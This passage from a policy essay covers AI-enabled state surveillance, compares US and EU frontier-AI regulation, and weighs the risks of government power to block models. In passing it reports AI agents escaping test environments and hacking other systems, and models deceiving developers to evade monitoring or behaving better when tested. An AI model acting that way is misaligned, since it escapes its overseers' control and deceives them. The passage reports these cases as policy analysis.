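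Constitutional rights may also shift surveillance into private hands instead of preventing it. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond gives the example of an almost perfect AI lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would let a suspect refuse a police test. US law also bans compulsory lie detector tests at work, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face and run the test, and nobody could enforce the ban.

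### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurement of whether AI helps a government suppress dissent comes from China in the 2010s, before large language models were widely used. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts. It matches the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and identifies 28,023 placed by police and other security bodies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

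Local officials bought more facial-recognition AI for security after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, these purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Rapid economic growth or some other factor could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also used the weather to estimate the effect. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it should not otherwise affect what the police buy. When the researchers counted only the unrest predicted by the weather, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

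It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how unrest in different prefectures responded to weather that usually makes it more likely. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the same increase raised unrest by only 0.69, about a quarter less.

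The reduction was roughly half where the police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI. Cameras without AI made no difference, which fits the idea that interpreting the footage was the bottleneck. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and assigned more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. Within two years of its first security contract in an area with unrest, an AI firm had produced about 49% more software and was three times as likely to start exporting.

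The finding that AI reduces unrest is the weakest of these. Its simplest version is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and Chinese news reports surely miss some protests. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Still, a one-quarter reduction in unrest would be large for facial-recognition software that could not follow a conversation.

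### Recent evidence from China and the United States

Newer research has examined how surveillance systems operate more than how well they work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from different countries. They include the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the police use in China's Xinjiang region, and Flock, a private network of number-plate cameras that many US police forces use. The others come from Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia.

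Researchers found features that make repression easier in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected the two to differ greatly. Police forces used data that other agencies had collected for administrative purposes. Rules against misuse had gaps, and staff ignored procedures that were meant to keep a human in charge. Some systems also recorded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups.

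Sania and colleagues also argue that repression does not require one central database. Security services and armies often run centralised systems with no formal oversight. Where systems are split among police forces and private suppliers, there may be many overseers, but each can blame another when something goes wrong.

The comparison deliberately leaves out how large the systems are, what they are for and how much harm they do. It is good evidence that a US camera network and a police platform in Xinjiang share design features, but not that they are equally dangerous. It also relies on public documents about systems that governments prefer not to publicize.

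China also supervises private companies' software. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) explain in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that since March 2022, large platforms have had to register recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization" with the internet regulator, and update their entries when the systems change. Similar rules for AI-generated media and chatbots require identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. The Chinese state can therefore watch what citizens post and influence what they see.

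The public evidence on US federal agencies is piecemeal. The agencies buy bulk data, and number-plate networks are spreading through US police forces. Ball links to a 404 Media report about police who used one such network, Flock, to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext to search his car for cannabis. He concludes from interviews with police, former spies and people at AI companies that only policy and budgets now prevent pervasive surveillance.

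Ball also imagines how an administration could combine these tools. The FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that build up posting histories over months and then join the chat groups where people organise protests. By the day of the march, the government knows who is coming, and facial recognition alerts the police when one of them steps over a line. Ball presents this as hypothetical but says every part of the technology is already in widespread use.

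The lack of proof that any agency has done this offers little reassurance. As Patel recalls, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years with secret court approval. Its lawyers argued that all the records were "relevant" to an investigation because some might be useful one day. The public found out only because Snowden leaked the documents.

### Amodei's four tools and his ranking of who might use them

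Surveillance is one of four tools that Amodei thinks could help a government seize power or keep it:

1. Fully autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions of armed drones could defeat any army, and it could also follow every citizen around.
2. Surveillance. An AI that read all of a country's communications could find pockets of disloyalty and help the government crush them before they grew.
3. Propaganda. An AI companion that had known someone for years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than television or social media.
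4. Strategic decision-making. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a ruler on diplomacy and war, and on how to get the most out of the other tools.

He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda illegitimate when a democracy turns them on its own people. He finds the other two harder to judge because democracies also need them for defence.

The evidence for these tools is uneven. Governments already use AI for surveillance, and the war in Ukraine has shown what drones can do, although Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. His argument about propaganda starts from people who have fallen in love with chatbots or become deluded while using them. Those cases are worrying, but they are weak evidence that a government could use AI to change a whole population's politics.

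Amodei ranks the possible culprits by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines all three, and he cites its use of AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. He puts democracies with advanced AI second and thinks some of their safeguards are already eroding.

Autocracies that host large datacenters but cannot build frontier models come third. They could still seize the datacenters and run other developers' models. AI companies come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do is illegal.

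This ranking makes sense for drone armies, but for surveillance it probably underrates smaller autocracies. A government can read its citizens' messages without a frontier model, and an open-weight model at $0.10 per million tokens may be good enough. Patel expects that by 2028 open models will be able to do any surveillance work that the leading companies now refuse. Chinese suppliers also sell complete surveillance systems abroad.

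### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise, at least for a while, but they doubt that it can reliably identify future opponents. A system that predicts behaviour produces a probability for each person, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the police investigate. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may become angry enough to turn against the regime, while raising it misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

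The problem is worse when opponents are rare. In a city of 10 million people where 1,000 will organise protests, a system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would give the police 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people, with no way to tell them apart. If the police raised the threshold so that the system flagged only 0.1% of innocent people, it would still flag about 10,000 of them and might catch only 500 organisers.

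Anastasopoulos and Lian do not expect better engineering to solve this. Citizens adapt by wearing masks, using code words and moving to private chats. Local officials in China must meet targets for keeping order, so they have reason to manipulate the figures. The researchers call the result "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control around sensitive moments and abruptly loosens it when people react.

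Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. In November 2022, after nearly three years of harsh lockdowns, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without containing any forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules. This is good evidence that a heavily monitored society can still surprise its rulers, but weaker evidence about AI, because people were angry about lockdowns, not a computer's false alarms.

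Newer models weaken some of this argument. A current model can work out what a blank sheet of paper means from a photograph of the crowd, which a keyword filter can't do. It can also learn a new code word from context, and it can investigate each person flagged by a cruder system by reading months of their messages before any police officer gets involved. If this cut the false alarm rate in the imaginary city to 0.01%, the police would have about 1,000 innocent people on their list instead of 100,000, and could easily watch them all.

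But even a model that understood every message perfectly might still fail to predict an uprising. Many people who join a protest did not plan to until they saw their neighbours in the street, so their old messages would not have revealed it. A model also has few real uprisings to learn from, and its other examples come from police files, which record whom the police suspected rather than who was dangerous. So the dilemma still holds for predicting a sudden revolt, but much less for finding people who are already organising one.

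A ruler may also not need very accurate surveillance. The facial-recognition systems that Beraja and colleagues studied must have made many mistakes, yet they seem to have reduced unrest. False alarms harm the regime less if the penalty is a warning or a small fine instead of prison, and some may even help it, because people who see that anyone can get into trouble tend to keep quiet.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call part of this power a "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They advise democratic activists to expose how often the systems fail, so that people stop censoring themselves. The advice is sensible while the state is mostly bluffing, but following it could get people arrested once the state can afford to read everything.

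## Rules for developers on risk assessment, testing and pacing

California and the European Union already regulate the companies that build frontier models, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws mostly require developers to assess and report on the dangers of their models. Of the three governments, only the EU can force a model off the market. A bill in Congress and a plan from Amodei would also let US officials halt a model's training.

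To see the differences more easily, suppose a US company with $50 billion in annual revenue starts training a model in January 2027, finishes in June, uses it only internally until September, and then releases it to the public.

### Which models the laws cover

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. A common rule of thumb for this number multiplies the model's parameters by the tokens in its training data, and then by six. If the imaginary company trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, it needs:

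6 × 2 trillion × 40 trillion = 4.8 × 10^26 operations

The model is therefore well above the compute threshold. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models starting at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

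Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but that figure doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, after two years an equally capable model would need about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold in both American laws. After four years it would fall below the European threshold too. A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost.

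Anthropic proposed a federal law in June 2026 with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations that would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic would review these figures every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on a model's capabilities. A capability threshold would be closer to the real concern, but someone would have to test each model's capabilities first, even if the model turned out to be exempt from the law's testing requirement.

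### From training to release under the existing laws

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of the risks, normally every three months | Disputed |
| Release | Publish a report on the model and its risks | Test the model, reduce serious risks and secure it against theft |
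| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report without undue delay |
| Who enforces the rules | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California doesn't require official approval of a developer's safety framework before training begins. The developer chooses its own tests and limits, and it can change them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes these voluntary commitments enforceable. But this guardrail is weak for a large company. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of the imaginary developer's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine would cost it $1.5 billion.

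From June to September, the company's staff and agents work with a model more capable than anything it sells. The Hugging Face break-in also involved an internal model. SB 53 requires the company to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of the risks from using models internally. But the model could be close to release before the office receives the first summary, and the office could not stop the company from using the model.

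European law is less clear about this period, because the AI Act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market and exempts research and testing before that point. The exemption may soon matter a great deal, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, which prompted the plans. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, an October report from The Next Web. The Commission could reply that a test is no longer just research once it reaches someone else's computers.

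When the company releases the model in September, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require outside testing, so the company can report that none took part. In the EU, the company has to test the model, including through adversarial testing. Most large developers follow a Code of Practice that the European Commission accepts as a way to comply, and the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

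The American laws define incidents narrowly. In California, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

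### The White House Accord

The leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) The accord is voluntary, and the companies promise to police themselves. More than two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) still found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

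The accord gained some deadlines in December. Reuters reported on the 3rd that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

The imaginary company would therefore have an auditor when it started training, but nobody could make it act on what the auditor found. The accord may still be useful if the standards turn out to be specific, because a legislature could later write them into law.

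### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on it and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The largest, perhaps five companies, would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

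Under this bill, losing control of a model counts as an incident even if it harms nobody, and so does the theft of a model's parameters. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill would also give the US government its first explicit blocking power over frontier models. If the secretary of commerce found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend its training, internal use or release. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, or $450 million over a full 45-day first order.

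This power suits emergencies better than slow-moving dangers. A model might spend months making its successors harder to control without a catastrophe being imminent at any point. Officials might not hear about the danger in time either. The outside organisations that assess the largest companies would have to refer such a risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but nobody would have to pass on reports about smaller developers. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents, so after an incident they would know only what the developer chose to tell them.

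The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. If a court then struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules could survive, and the country would have less regulation than it has now.

Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broader AI law, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That law would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

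### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei wants the government to test every frontier model routinely instead of waiting for an emergency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained why his company, Anthropic, had until then supported only transparency laws such as SB 53. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have required useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his position after the company's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be unusually good at hacking.

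His proposal follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. A qualified outside body would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release, or reverse it, if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

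The comparison with aircraft is helpful but makes AI testing seem more reliable than it is. Engineers have investigated crashes for a century and know a great deal about how planes fail. Nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. The June plan also shared a weakness with SB 53, because an AI model, unlike an airliner still in the factory, can do damage before it is released.

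### The November principles

Amodei (2026) addressed that weakness on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule tying more capable models to better safety.

The imaginary company would have to assess the risks before starting training in January and again before using the model internally in June. Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check whether its precautions worked as described. A government agency or its licensed testers would examine the model, and officials could block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily.

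The last element could stop a model that posed no immediate danger. Officials would set capability thresholds, and a developer could not pass one without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train". In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers the thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer.

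Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Dario Amodei chose the wrong way to pace AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He supports the power to block models, but he expects officials and developers to argue over every decision because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. A limit on computing power would avoid much of that argument, but it would slow safe and dangerous research equally, and companies might hide or relabel some of their work.

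Anthropic is already trying parts of the plan. It has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

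A law against recursive self-improvement would have to distinguish it from developers' everyday work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which no system can do yet. But companies are gradually getting closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

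Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes cases that a law would have to settle, such as a company using a coding agent to improve its training software, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best result. Lorica doubts that a ban would mean much without a clear definition.

Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait. For example, a company that finished training such a model in June could not use it for this work until August or September.

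The wait would delay progress by less than its length suggests, because the company could carry on with its previous model. Suppose the new model makes research *r* times as fast. In a wait of *W* days, the company does work that would have taken *W*/*r* days with the new model, so it loses:

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days

With a 60-day wait, the company loses 10 days if the new model makes research 20% faster and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The losses add up over several models.

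More detailed forecasts also give modest delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar figure for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. If it covered only "significantly" better models, a company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps.

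In September Amodei argued that slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His proposed wait would gain far less than that unless an agency extended it, and Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. The Reuters report *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors.

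The six-week training delay may achieve even less. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

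A short wait could still be worthwhile if evaluators used it to examine a model before it worked on its successor's code. Anthropic sensibly lets its new models do safety and security work during the 14 days, but evaluators would have to watch for a loophole, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Someone would have to examine the work itself to decide its purpose.

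### Who pays the evaluators

In Amodei's September essay, companies would commit voluntarily to embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He compares the voluntary arrangement to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

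Karpf's argument about pay is harder to answer. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Either way, an evaluator has a reason not to upset the company.

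Lorica has a similar worry about private testing firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many bad securities got top grades. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests whether electrical goods and other products are safe. But manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too. Its verdicts are credible partly because insurers and shops rely on them, so it would lose far more than one customer's fee if it approved a dangerous product. No one yet relies on AI evaluators in the same way.

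The November plan answers part of Karpf's objection. The government would license the evaluators, and a company could not dismiss them if the law required it to admit them. To keep developers from paying their evaluators directly, a regulator could charge every frontier developer a fee and choose the evaluators itself. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency pays its bank examiners from the fees it charges banks.

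Public inspectors can also become dependent on the firms they inspect. The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to delegate, because few people understand frontier models and most of those people work for the developers.

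### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that regulated firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks accuses Amodei of this, and his reasoning is much like Andreessen's. He argues that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

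Critics elsewhere are also uneasy about who is proposing the rules. In the conservative National Review, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, finds a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

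The best reply to Sacks is that small companies would not have to pay for compliance. Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, and SB 53 exempts smaller ones from most of its duties. The rules need not burden businesses that customize models either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts another company's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

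Sacks's argument is stronger for companies just above the line. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.02% of the imaginary company's revenue. Exempting companies below the line also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly those anyone can download and alter.

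Regulatory capture is easier to judge from the details of proposed rules than from the general idea of regulation, and the details here are evidence both for and against it. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost its rivals more. It also did not rule out federal preemption, which stops states from making their own rules. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposed law, called for "surgical" preemption. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), another frontier developer's blueprint from the same month would have incorporated the state laws into a federal one and then overridden the states. Safety advocates also said that a bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn was weaker than the main one already there.

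On the other hand, Amodei now says that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees with him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They also agree that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from state laws and lawsuits would ask for the opposite. The proposed wait would also hurt the leading developer most, since it would have to set aside the best model while its competitors caught up.

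Some sceptics think the warnings are good for business. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The timing is a reason to check Anthropic's claims, but METR's estimate of the company's progress suggests the trend is real.

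Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. They do not need it, as OpenAI's pauses showed, but a company that slows down alone cannot make the others do the same. As Amodei puts it, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

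Karpf mainly objects to the industry setting its own pace at all. He thinks Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to have delayed going public, and he expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way. He cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm under existing law.

That would help with ordinary harms, but a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and a company might be unable to pay for the damage. The November plan also moves the final decision from the companies to a public agency. To resist the companies, the agency would need staff who understood the models and could test them without the developers' help. The FRONTIER Act would create a new office to oversee developers but provides no money to hire anyone.

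## How the power to block AI can be abused and how to limit it

An agency that can block AI models may get what it wants from a developer without blocking anything. Suppose the imaginary company with $50 billion in revenue expects a new model to bring in half of that. A 60-day suspension would cost it about $4 billion. If an official hints that the review will go faster once the model stops criticising the president, the company may well agree. No court would review the pressure, because there would be no order to challenge.

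The US government already has some power to punish AI companies, as the Pentagon showed when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that this power "faces few clear limits" and endangers constitutionally protected speech. He considers guardrails on the government as urgent as those on developers.

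### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, a philosopher who also helped create the race model, makes the most far-reaching case for preventive control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

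Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. If a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough, the US government could have banned nuclear physics, but students and foreign scientists would have worked out the secret anyway. In the version he calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and governments then confiscate glass, pay informants and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

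The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

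1. States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly condemns the act.
2. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

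Changing people's motives would not help much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some weapons a single attacker would be enough. He therefore concentrates on preventive policing, which would stop the lone attacker, and global governance, which would stop states that have a reason to strike first or to race each other, including to build superintelligence.

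He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. That no longer seems far-fetched, because in the surveillance calculations above, having AI look at 100 million American cameras cost about $97 a year per inhabitant, excluding equipment.

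Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He also does not say that the Panopticon would be worth having. It could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government that adopted a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future ruler would only have to switch it on.

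He offers two replies to this danger. The first is that engineers could design the system so that several independent parties had to agree before anyone saw the data. The second is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis. This second reply is a good reason to write the rules for emergency powers before an emergency, but a much weaker reason to install the cameras, since a frightened government could take them over.

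For frontier AI, the hypothesis justifies much less surveillance than a Panopticon. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they know months in advance that they will, so inspectors can visit their datacenters without monitoring people's homes. But this works only while few organizations have models with dangerous abilities. Once anyone could download a model that helped people make biological weapons, AI would start to resemble the easy bomb.

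### Caplan's warning about world government

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks efforts to prevent a catastrophe could do more harm than the catastrophe itself. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter that he quotes on the blog Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He thinks one way this could happen is if "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government".

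His argument depends on how totalitarian states fail. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he identifies succession as their weak point, because the system survives only if each new ruler still believes in it. While free countries exist, future leaders learn about life there and may lose faith. The regime could isolate them, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its elite indefinitely.

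Caplan also worries about any technology that helps with succession. Advanced AI might help, since a ruler could leave the state to a system trained to continue his policies.

Caplan admits that the 5% is a guess, and he says he has never lost sleep over the danger. He also doubted that AI was a greater threat to his readers than air travel. That was easier to believe in 2008 than after the break-in at Hugging Face. His argument about succession does not depend on either judgement, but it applies mainly to global control. If the United States blocks an American model, other countries can still compete and set a better example.

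A treaty that put the world's AI chips under one authority would come closer to what Caplan fears. Supporters of such treaties often make a misleading comparison between chips and uranium. Uranium has few uses besides bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the metal and ignore the people who use the electricity. AI chips have as many uses as other computers, so inspectors might have to look at what everybody runs on them to find the forbidden uses.

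### The danger of waiting too long

Governments that delay taking control of AI may lose the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI and describes five of them as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

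He starts from a plan in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored datacenters, and let rival states check compliance. The plan relies on the fact that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government can therefore prevent training by watching a small number of sites, but once the model has been trained, it has to watch almost every machine that could run it.

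Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates that Barnett cites. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the slowest rate and less than one at the fastest. Developers are learning to spread training across many small sites, and smugglers are moving chips to places where no government counts them.

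Barnett thinks nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare now. Under his plan, new AI chips would work only if they reported their location. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power instead of owning chips, chipmaking would stay in a few places, and developers would have to report what their models can do. He describes the costs today as relatively small.

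These measures may cost little, but they would give governments a lot of power. If chips work only where officials allow, officials can switch off a newspaper's computers as well as a smuggler's. If people rent computing power from a few cloud companies, the government can pressure those companies. Barnett expects that slowing AI for more than a few months would also require limits on research, which states might enforce by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He weighs the political obstacles to these measures but does not examine how a government might abuse them.

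Even so, his distinction between training and running a model should interest people who fear the Panopticon, because blocking a few training runs is a narrow form of control. If governments can't block training runs, they may have to choose between no control and watching everyone's computers.

### A model of the two risks

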